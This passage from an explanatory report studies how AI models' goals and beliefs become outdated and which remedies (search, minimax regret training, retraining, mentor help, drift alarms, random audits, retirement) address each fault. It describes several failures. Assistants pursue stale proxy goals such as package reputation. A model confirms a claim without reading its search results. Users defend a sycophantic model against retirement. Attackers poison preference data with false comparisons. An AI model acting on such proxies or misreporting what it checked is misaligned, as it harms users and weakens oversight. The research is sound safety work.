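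The study also lacks a control trained on the later data. The researchers argue that choosing t₀ at random reduces the effect of long-term trends, but the test always comes after the training, so a steady trend still affects the results. If a share price doubles and a model's errors stay at the same percentage of the price, its squared error in dollars quadruples, even though the model has not become worse. Eleven of the 32 datasets are share prices, so this could account for some of the decline.

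### Changed inputs or a broken proxy?

One comparison in the study does work as a control. The neural network's error rose sharply on the weather data, but ridge regression stayed accurate on the same data for several years. Because a simple linear formula kept working, the inputs must still have been informative, and the data can't have become much harder to predict. The network probably failed because it had learned something about those inputs that didn't hold outside its training year. Vela and colleagues conclude from cases like this that drift in the data can't by itself explain or predict when a model will fail.

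The seasonal errors also suggest that the inputs changed. When the researchers trained the same kind of network on three months of weather instead of a full year, its errors followed the seasons much more closely and reached higher peaks. A network trained only on winter weather does badly every summer because its training data didn't cover summer conditions, and it recovers when winter returns because what it learned still applies.

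The waiting-time model is a closer example of a broken proxy. The researchers retrained a ridge regression on a three-month window that they moved through the hospital records. The waiting patients' average age and their gender each raised the predicted wait in some windows, lowered it in others and made no difference in the rest. A model frozen when older patients meant longer waits would adjust its predictions in the wrong direction after that relationship reversed. However, coefficients can also change sign when two inputs carry similar information. If older patients mostly come in the morning, the regression can shift weight between age and time of day while its predictions barely change. The study doesn't distinguish between these explanations, so its evidence for broken proxies is weaker than its evidence for model ageing in general. The system described earlier that estimated flu cases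 from internet searches is a clearer example of a broken proxy.

The hospital datasets concern queues, where a bad prediction mostly wastes time. A medical risk model can also become less accurate because people act on its predictions, an effect that no simulation on old records can reproduce. Suppose a frozen model predicts that certain patients will get a dangerous infection, and doctors learn to treat those patients at once. Fewer of them fall ill, and the predictions start to look like false alarms. The features that the model relies on have stopped predicting illness because doctors used the predictions to prevent it.

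A frozen assistant that takes actions could have the same effect on its surroundings. If millions of users install whatever packages it recommends, those packages become more attractive to attackers, so the assistant's reliance on reputation could help break the link between reputation and security. This is plausible, but none of these experiments tested it.

### Could a goal last for millions of years?

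The evidence so far covers a few years at most. Claims about decades or longer rest on argument, much of it about systems that don't yet exist. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would make it technically feasible to build an institution that pursues nearly any chosen goal for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. They define AGI as AI that can perform every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They don't predict that anyone will build such an institution.

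The first step is to preserve a statement of the goal. Writing loses a great deal, since nobody can ask the authors of the Bible what they would have thought about a new technology. An institution could instead store an entire AI system that understands the goal and can judge new cases. Digital copies can last almost without error. If each of n copies of a bit has an independent probability p of flipping before the next repair, a majority vote gives the wrong answer with probability

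Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over all k > n/2.

With p = 0.01, that is about 3 in 10,000 for three copies, 1 in 100,000 for five and 1 in 80 million for nine. The formula assumes that the copies fail independently, so the institution would keep them in many places, where no single fire or earthquake could reach them all.

The harder step is making sure that working systems keep acting on the stored goal. They have to learn about the world, and learning may change their values if those are tangled up with everything else they know, as human values seem to be. Finnveden and colleagues propose frequently resetting systems to a well-tested state. For an important decision, the institution could start several fresh copies of the original, give each the necessary information in a different order, and compare their judgments. Less-informed copies could also supervise more experienced ones and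 report any that seemed to have abandoned the goal.

Finally, the institution has to survive its enemies. The authors assume it already has uncontested military and economic power, and argue that it could keep that power because loyal AI systems could do all the essential work and watch everyone else. Past regimes depended on soldiers and officials who could change sides, and on leaders who died. It is uncertain how much the leaders' deaths mattered. The authors cite one writer who considers succession the main source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China, but also an analysis which found that abolishing ageing would keep the average dictator in power only four years longer.

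They are confident that a civilization could remain stable on Earth for millions of years, since it could stop changing. They are less sure that it could avoid value drift, because they know of no argument that rules out every source of it. They think a society that lasts trillions of years is more likely than not to be feasible, and that the argument justifies a probability of at least 20 percent.

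### What a stable goal preserves

Whether such stability would be good depends on what the goal refers to. Finnveden and colleagues give several examples of goals an institution could preserve. One is to ensure that future decisions are democratic. People can change what they vote for while this goal stays the same, so stability protects their ability to change course. Another is to do what a particular group of humans *would have wanted*. That goal can respond to new facts, but the group's values are fixed at the date they were recorded. If people later come to want something else for good reasons, the institution will keep pursuing a stale goal.

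A proxy goal would be worse, and all of these safeguards would protect it. Error correction restores the stored goal whether or not it was the right one. Majority voting removes only errors that differ between copies, and all copies of the assistant share the same proxy.

Supervision by fresh copies could even undo a correction. For example, one copy of the assistant might learn over years of work to distrust reputation, and recommend an obscure package. A fresh copy that aims at security can read the evidence and approve the decision, but one that aims at reputation will understand the same evidence, conclude that the older copy has drifted and recommend a reset. Finnveden and colleagues ask how to tell drift from an appropriate reaction to new information, and answer that it depends on the goal. That is correct, but it doesn't help much when an institution doesn't know it has the wrong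 goal.

They also argue that lock-in would need only a relatively easy form of alignment, in which the AI's values are similar enough to its makers' own. Temporal drift makes this riskier than it sounds, because situations in which the two sets of values lead to different choices can become common even if they were rare at the start. An institution could avoid this by halting technological and social change, which the authors discuss as an extreme way to prevent value drift. Proxy goals that matched the makers' values at the start would then remain a good guide to them.

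### Would turnover and correction come first?

The retirement schedules are a strong practical reason not to extrapolate from today's models to permanent ones. At 16 months per model, ten replacements take about 13 years. If each replacement has an independent chance q of removing a stale proxy, the proxy survives all ten with probability (1 − q)¹⁰, which is 35 percent when q is 0.1 and 3 percent when q is 0.3. Once a proxy has visibly failed, newer training data will include some of its failures, so q should often be substantial.

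But the replacements may not be independent. If a company trains each new assistant on the previous one's answers, or gives its reviewers the same instructions every time, one mistake could carry over to every later model. Customers can also resist a replacement. VentureBeat reported that users campaigned to save GPT-4o, and that one observer saw the campaign as a symptom, because the model had become so good at pleasing people that they defended it against retirement. This resembles the trust trap in Tomašev and colleagues' equations. But OpenAI kept control of the schedule, and has set January 2027 as the end of API access for the remaining versions of GPT-4o.

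Competition between developers also differs from the process that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman mainly describe. The economist Robin Hanson makes a similar distinction in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), a review complaining that a book by the philosopher William MacAskill mixes up two routes to fixed values. In the first, an immortal power takes over the world and forbids any deviation. In the second, decentralized competition in a stable universe makes the fittest values the most common. Commercial turnover is an obstacle to the first route as long as nobody has taken over. It offers less protection against the second, because the market selects for what customers reward. For example, if customers judge packages by reputation, an assistant that also judges them that way will sell well.

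A broader objection, one of the most common according to Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), is that the effects of present actions "wash out" over long enough periods. Applied to stale goals, this would mean that a mistake in a model trained today matters for a few years and then disappears under later changes. That is probably right for an ordinary commercial model. Finnveden and colleagues reply to the general objection with an argument from probability. If society has a fixed chance each year of entering a state that it never leaves, it will almost certainly enter one eventually. With a chance of 0.1 percent a year, the probability is 63 percent after a thousand years and over 99 percent after five thousand. But the chance need not stay fixed, and it could fall towards zero if people learned to recognize and avoid such states.

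MacAskill thinks there may be much less time than that. In Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, he gives a more than one in three chance that an *intelligence explosion*, in which AI rapidly accelerates its own progress, starts within ten years. If it led to explosive technological and industrial growth, he expects many new ways of making things last to arrive in quick succession. This is one person's estimate of when the technology might exist. Finnveden and colleagues allow that almost nobody may want to build an institution they couldn't later change.

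People might also build correction into the system from the start. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution could resist every source of change except a few that its founders endorse, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. They also see an advantage in AI systems that try to do what a central authority intends, rather than merely share its goals, because such systems would ask for clarification in unfamiliar situations. This would catch many errors, but it depends on the system recognizing that a situation is unfamiliar. An assistant that pursues reputation wouldn't find anything unclear about a compromised package with a million downloads, so someone outside the system would have to question its choice and have the power to change it.

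## Which remedies keep a model's goals current, and what does each miss?

Remedies for staleness differ in what they repair. Giving a model today's date, a search tool or a current document corrects its outdated beliefs. Changing its training, either before release or in later updates, can repair its goal. Requests for help, drift alarms and retirement dates don't change the model but limit the harm it does before somebody notices the problem. A developer who treats the wrong fault may see the model's answers improve and wrongly conclude that the actual fault is gone.

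### Supplying the date

The easiest remedy is to put today's date in the model's instructions. Gemini's reactions to dates in 2025 and 2026 showed that a model may treat the date as false, and one that accepts it may not apply it. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) tested this remedy in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, using 50 pieces of official guidance with known end dates. They gave four models each document twice, once with a date when the guidance still applied and once with a later date. Changing the date alone had little effect on the answers. When they also stated when the guidance had stopped applying, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model switched to the new answer in all 50 cases, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model did so in 47 or 50, depending on the format.

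A model's failure when given only the date is partly excusable, because old guidance is often still correct and a date doesn't show whether anyone has replaced it. A date helps most when the model also has a record of what changed and when. Somebody has to write that record before it can help with a recent change, such as attackers taking over a package last week.

Developers can also build dates into training. In *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases*, Dhingra, Cole and colleagues (2021) trained a language model on news texts from 2010 to 2018, each with its year in front. On facts from 2019 and 2020, it scored 22.2 out of 100, against 19.8 for the same model trained without the years. The larger benefit was that the researchers could add a new year's news with about a thirtieth of the training steps of a full retraining, and the model kept its older facts.

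### Search helps most when the model reads what it finds

In *Retrieved but Not Read*, Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, and several open-weight models on 225 facts that changed after the models' training cutoffs, such as which club a footballer plays for. Search raised the models' accuracy at checking claims by 27 to 42 percentage points.

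Many of the remaining errors came from models that searched but didn't read the pages they found. The researchers gave Luna the date as 8 August 2026 and asked whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal. Enrique Lores had taken over on 1 March, but Luna ran one search, opened none of the 18 results and confirmed the claim, citing an outdated article on PayPal's own site.

When every model received the same search results, answers were out of date 6.4 percent of the time if the model opened no page and 1.3 percent if it cited a page it had opened. This difference doesn't prove that reading would have prevented the errors, because models may open fewer pages for some kinds of question. A direct test on 50 sports claims is better evidence. Gemma 4 31B endorsed the outdated claim 14 times when it had to find the right page itself, and never when the researchers put that page in the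 prompt. The much smaller Qwen3 8B still made 8 errors with the page in the prompt, down from 16.

Reading more pages also exposes a model to conflicting information. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (Hu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested a range of models on questions about fast-changing subjects. Search raised the accuracy of GPT-5.4, the best of them, from 48.6 to 70.1 percent. The main cause of the two leading systems' remaining errors was conflicting pages, which misled a model that had already found the evidence it needed.

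A model that always trusts the newest page can still be wrong, because that page may answer a slightly different question. For example, a user may ask who among all winners has won the most Album of the Year awards, while the newest page says only which artist has won the most. Hu and colleagues found that two earlier test sets hid this problem. Nearly all of the misleading pages in them were older than the correct ones, so a model could do well by picking the newest page.

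Search can also lead a model to abandon a correct answer. Ahmed and colleagues found that a single outdated document overturned 30 percent of a Llama model's correct answers and 37 percent of a Qwen model's. These rates roughly doubled when the prompt told the models to follow the document. In a separate stress test, GPT-5.5 abandoned 74 of 83 correct medical answers. Ranking search results partly by date reduced such errors by 4.6 to 10 percentage points, but it helped less when dates were missing and could increase errors when dates were wrong. The software assistant could be misled in the same way by a genuine security review written before the attack.

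### Why better information can leave the goal unchanged

All of these tests score answers to factual questions, so a perfect score would show only that the model's beliefs were current. New facts don't change a goal that is fixed on a feature. For example, an assistant that pursues reputation as a proxy would use search to look up download counts and recent praise, and so pursue that proxy more accurately.

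In part of their study, Walters and colleagues asked three open-weight models for a player's current club and measured how strongly each layer of the network supported the old club and the new one. The prompt contained conflicting statements about the club, including a fact sheet that named the old one. When Qwen3 8B answered incorrectly, the new club was ahead for part of the upper layers, but the old one overtook it just before the output. This does not establish that the model took in a new fact and still acted on outdated training, because the old answer may have come from the fact sheet. The study also measured which fact a model states, which is quite different from which packages it prefers.

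### Training against the worst case

Minimax regret training tries to repair the goal before release. The *regret* of a policy π in a level θ is how far its return falls short of the best possible return there:

G_R(π; θ) = max V_R(θ) − V_R(π; θ).

Ordinary training maximizes the average return over a fixed mix of levels, so rare failures hardly count. Minimax training looks for the policy that does best on whichever mix is worst for it:

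minimize over π: max_Λ G_R(π; Λ),

where Λ is any mix of levels and G_R(π; Λ) is the average regret over that mix. An adversary, which is a second part of the training program, chooses the mix. If the assistant recommends compromised packages, the adversary keeps sending requests that involve them until it stops.

Theorem 1, described earlier, showed that a policy can pass ordinary training and still pursue the proxy in deployment. Theorem 2 in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* rules this out for minimax training. If training finds a policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum, then

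V_R(π; deployment) ≥ max V_R(deployment) − ε.

Policies can observe which level they are in, so some policy acts optimally in every level, and the minimum worst-case regret is 0. A policy within ε of that minimum therefore has a regret of at most ε on every mix of levels, including the deployment mix.

This bound doesn't depend on β, the share of distinguishing levels in deployment. In the earlier example, the assistant could fall short by more than 0.48 in its sixth year. With a worst-case regret of 0.01, it would fall short by at most 0.01 in any year. But 0.01 is a much harder target for minimax training than for ordinary training, because minimax training has to come within 0.01 of the best return on the single worst request rather than on average.

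Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea with a simulated mouse in mazes on a 15-by-15 grid. The cheese was usually in the top left corner in one environment and on a dish in another. In a third, the mouse collected keys to open chests. Most training levels there had 3 keys and 10 chests, while the test levels had 10 keys and 3 chests. The researchers varied α, the share of distinguishing levels in training, from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10.

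With ordinary training, the mouse learned the proxy in the corner and chest environments until levels that distinguish the proxy from the intended goal made up around 10 percent of training. In the dish environment 1 percent was enough, and in CoinRun 2 percent, so developers can infer little about the share one task needs from the share that worked in another.

The regret-based methods store levels on which the agent seems to have high regret and train on those more often. In the corner environment, all the methods worked when 1 percent of levels were distinguishing, and some worked with fewer. The strongest version, ACCEL, also makes small edits to the stored levels. When the researchers gave it the exact best score for each level, it performed well in all three environments at every α above 0.

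Developers rarely know the best possible score, but they can estimate regret as the highest return the agent has achieved on a level minus its recent average. With this estimate, ACCEL did worse than ordinary training in the chest environment, where the agent rarely gets a high return in a distinguishing level by chance. The software assistant could have the same problem. Suppose a compromised package earns 0.2 and a secure alternative would earn 1, but the assistant has always chosen the compromised one. Its best return and recent average are both 0.2, so the estimated regret is 0 when the true regret is 0.8. The adversary would therefore pass over requests the assistant needs to train on.

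Temporal drift is a harder problem because α may be exactly 0, which leaves a method that only replays levels with no failures to replay. In the main experiments, ACCEL's edits couldn't turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one either. When the researchers allowed edits that could, ACCEL prevented goal misgeneralization even at α = 0. This is encouraging because developers can invent a compromised package before any attack happens. But the people who wrote those edits had designed the maze and knew that the cheese could move. A tool that edits a package's code, maintainers and download count covers attacks on packages. It doesn't cover changes that nobody thought to make editable, and Theorem 2's guarantee applies only to levels that training can produce.

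The invented situations used in minimax training also need correct rewards. Developers can easily assign these for a compromised package because they know which code they altered, but they can't assign them for a standard that doesn't exist yet. If reviewers score by today's standard, the training will teach that standard more thoroughly. The method is therefore a promising defence against stale proxies but doesn't protect against stale targets, and the evidence for it so far comes from small agents in mazes.

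### Predicting the next model from earlier ones

If a model's weights changed in a regular way from one update to the next, a developer could extend the trend to predict next year's model. Madaan, Chopra and Cho (2025), in *Temporal Generalization*, tested this on six tasks: predicting news text, summarizing news, tagging news stories, sorting scientific papers by subject, identifying land use from satellite images and classifying students in school portraits by sex. The models had 70 to 770 million parameters, and the researchers used no future data to build or tune them.

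If θₜ stands for the weights after the latest update, the simplest extrapolation is

θ̃ = θₜ + a(θₜ − θₜ₋₁),

where a sets the size of the step. Other methods averaged the latest weights with older ones, or shrank them all by the same factor. None reliably did better than the latest model as it stood. Shrinking the weights helped on news text and summaries but not on the other tasks. Extrapolation did worse than the latest model. When the researchers used future data to find the best value of a for the summaries, it was often below 1 and sometimes negative. A negative value means that a step back towards the older model would have worked better than a step forward.

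Madaan and colleagues conclude that predicting the future requires explicit assumptions about how the world changes, and that no method of reusing old weights can replace them. They measured accuracy and fit to text rather than goals, but there is little reason to expect goals to be easier to forecast. *ProgressGym* extrapolated people's preferences instead of weights and found no consistent advantage either. Fresh data clearly helped. On later news summaries, a model trained once, in January 2012, had perplexity up to about 30 percent higher than a model updated every month.

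### Retraining and new preference data

Whether an update changes a model's values may depend on which training stage developers repeat. After pre-training on a large body of text, a language model usually goes through *supervised fine-tuning*, in which it learns to imitate example answers, and then *preference optimization*, in which it learns to favour the better of two answers. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) followed Llama 3 and Qwen3 models of 3 to 8 billion parameters through both stages. At many points during training, they asked each model 550 questions on contested topics such as immigration and abortion, and used GPT-4o to classify the answers as supportive, neutral or opposed.

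Fine-tuning set the models' stances quickly. When the 3-billion-parameter Llama model was fine-tuned on real chatbot conversations, the probability of a neutral answer on immigration rose by 0.38 within the first tenth of training. When it was fine-tuned on machine-written instructions instead, the probability of a supportive answer rose by 0.15. Both datasets are mainly meant to teach models to follow instructions, not to shape their views on immigration.

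Preference optimization on two standard datasets then changed these stances much less. Bhatia and colleagues explain that the preferred and rejected answers in such data mostly differ in style and length, and seldom in the values they express. They call the resulting change minimal, which slightly understates it, because one algorithm, SimPO, raised the probability of a supportive answer on climate change by 0.27, more than the 0.15 that fine-tuning on machine-written instructions produced for immigration.

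To separate the effect of the data from that of the algorithm, the researchers built 9,453 pairs in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it. When the supportive answer was preferred, support on immigration rose by 0.53 with DPO and 0.15 with SimPO, but didn't rise with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that developers often use for RLHF. When the opposing answer was preferred, DPO moved the model only partly toward opposition, because the fine-tuned model had rarely taken that side. PPO and DPO both limit how far a model moves from its earlier version, and relaxing that limit in PPO allowed larger changes.

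These results suggest that a light update could easily fail to correct a stale target. Suppose the software company collects 10,000 new comparisons after customers begin to expect traceable packages. If both answers in a pair recommend packages of unknown origin, as an old model's answers often will, the reviewer's choice doesn't show whether they prefer traceable packages. If the answers differ on traceability in only 2 percent of pairs, just 200 comparisons contain information about the new standard. The company would probably do better to fine-tune on examples written to apply the new standard, or to build pairs that differ on exactly this point.

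The reviewers' instructions matter as well. Tomašev and colleagues endorse the view that these comparisons record whether an answer meets criteria suited to its context, rather than what users truly prefer. If so, a company that collects new comparisons under old criteria will still get the old standard.

Some values may be even harder to change. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) proposes classifying a value as "pre-train locked" if lighter methods fail to change it, and then continuing pre-training on texts chosen to express the value developers want. This takes far more work than collecting new comparisons.

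It isn't clear how far the findings of Bhatia and colleagues extend to goals, because they measured models' stated opinions. An assistant could endorse traceability when asked and still choose packages by reputation. Bhatia and colleagues do cite a 2026 post by Engels and colleagues that reports a similar pattern in the safety behaviour of Google's Gemini, so the effect may not be confined to small models.

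Repeated updates also have to preserve what was right. The survey *Beyond Static Models* (2026) gives an objective for such updates that, apart from an optional memory term, amounts to

loss = misfit to current preferences + λ × distance from earlier behaviour.

A large λ protects behaviour that developers have already tested, but it protects a stale proxy equally well, because the second term contains no information about which parts of the earlier behaviour are obsolete.

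### Updates can be steered

Any model that follows people's changing judgments is at risk of manipulation, and a few people may be enough to manipulate it if informative comparisons are scarce. In the example above, an attacker could add 250 false comparisons about traceability, which would outnumber the 200 genuine ones but make up only 2.4 percent of the data. This is an inference from how few value contrasts standard preference data contains, and Bhatia and colleagues didn't test such an attack.

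Steering doesn't require an attacker. Bhatia and colleagues mention a wider concern that training on machine-generated data can create feedback loops that entrench social biases. The software assistant could create its own loop if it teaches users to trust popular packages and the company then retrains it on what those users approve of. The update would then reinforce the proxy.

The company could review by hand the data that bears on values, which is feasible because it is a small share of the total. It could also raise λ to limit how far any single update moves the model. But a higher λ would slow legitimate changes as well as attacks, and someone would still have to decide which changes are legitimate.

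### Asking for help

The remaining remedies assume that the others will miss some stale goals. One is to have the model ask a person for help whenever it meets something unfamiliar. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) let a CoinRun agent that had learned to ignore the coin ask for advice on its next move. A second agent, trained on levels with the coin in varied places, stood in for a human expert.

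Asking for help improved the results, but when the researchers had the agent ask whenever it was unsure of its next move, it mostly asked at the right-hand wall, after it had already passed the coin. Asking at random moments worked significantly better and did about as well as using an anomaly detector that looked for unusual scenes.

To find out what was missing, Trinh and colleagues trained two programs on the test levels themselves to decide when to ask. The program given the screen image asked 11.4 percent of the time when a coin was present and never when it was absent. The program given only the agent's internal state asked less often when a coin was present (6.1 percent of the time) than when it was absent (13.4 percent). The researchers suggest that the agent's internal state doesn't represent the coin. This fits the earlier finding that a coin had no discernible effect on the critic's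 estimates. Language models learn from much broader data, so they may well represent features that never affected their reward.

Uncertainty could even mislead the software assistant. It saw the familiar package thousands of times in training and the lesser-known one rarely, so it might ask for help with the lesser-known package, which is safe, and install the familiar one, which is compromised, without asking.

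### Why slow drift may never look unfamiliar

A drift alarm checks the data for changes instead of relying on the model to detect them. Rahman and Tabassum (2026), in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, simulated one on 1.35 million loans issued between 2007 and 2018. Their model predicts which borrowers will default. Each year, a rule compares new loans with recent ones to determine whether to retrain the model, adjust its probabilities or do nothing. They assigned a penalty of 5 units to retraining and 1 unit to an adjustment.

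| Policy from 2010 to 2018 | Average AUC | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0.608 | 0 |
| Update when the alarm goes off | 0.641 | 12 |
| Retrain every year | 0.661 | 45 |

AUC is the probability that the model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random borrower who repaid, so guessing scores 0.5. The alarm captured about 62 percent of the benefit of yearly retraining for about 27 percent of the cost. Its one retraining and two adjustments should cost 7, so the total of 12 presumably includes the initial training. The evidence is also weak because it comes from a single dataset with nine yearly tests, and Rahman and Tabassum appear to have chosen the alarm's thresholds using the same years they tested it on.

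Their rule compares each year with roughly the previous three, so it can miss slow drift, as can the monthly alarm described earlier. If the loans shifted steadily by 0.01 a year on the drift measure, the measured difference would be about 0.02 every year. That is below the threshold of about 0.03, so the rule would do nothing, even if accuracy had fallen. Comparing each year with the launch data would catch this drift, but it wouldn't catch a change in the right response to the same inputs. A package page with a million downloads, for example, can look identical before and after an attack.

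To check accuracy, the rule also relies on the lender eventually learning which borrowers defaulted, but the user of a compromised package may never learn that it was compromised.

The success of random asking in CoinRun suggests a simple alternative: checking decisions at random. Suppose the assistant makes 1,000 recommendations a month, 2 percent of them are for compromised packages, and a security expert checks 20 at random. In one month, the expert has a 33 percent chance of seeing at least one bad recommendation (1 − 0.98²⁰). Over a year, with 240 checks, the chance is about 99 percent. This can work even when nothing looks unusual, but the expert has to judge security from current information, because a reviewer who relied on reputation, as the assistant does, would approve every compromised package.

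A retirement date needs no detector either. At the invented rate used earlier, an assistant that relies on memory would recommend an unsafe package 13 percent of the time after 16 months and 41 percent after five years. Retiring it at 16 months limits the harm from slow drift even if no one understands the cause. Retirement does little about a sudden break in the first month, doesn't remove copies that the developer no longer controls, and helps only if the replacement doesn't have the same proxy.

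The table compares what each remedy can do about the three faults.

| Remedy | Stale belief | Stale proxy | Stale target | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date, search, documents | Often corrects it | Leaves it in place | Supplies the new standard, which the model may not adopt | Someone has published the change |
| Minimax regret training | No direct effect | Can prevent it | Can entrench it | Developers can produce and reward the right situations in advance |
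| Retraining on new examples | Corrects it up to the new cutoff | Can remove it | Can replace it | The examples contrast old and new behaviour |
| Asking for help | Helps if the model notices a gap | Helps if the situation looks unfamiliar | Rarely helps | The model registers what has changed |
| Random expert checks | Can reveal it | Can reveal it | Can reveal it | The expert applies current facts and standards |
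| Retirement date | Limits the harm | Limits the harm | Limits the harm | The replacement doesn't share the fault |
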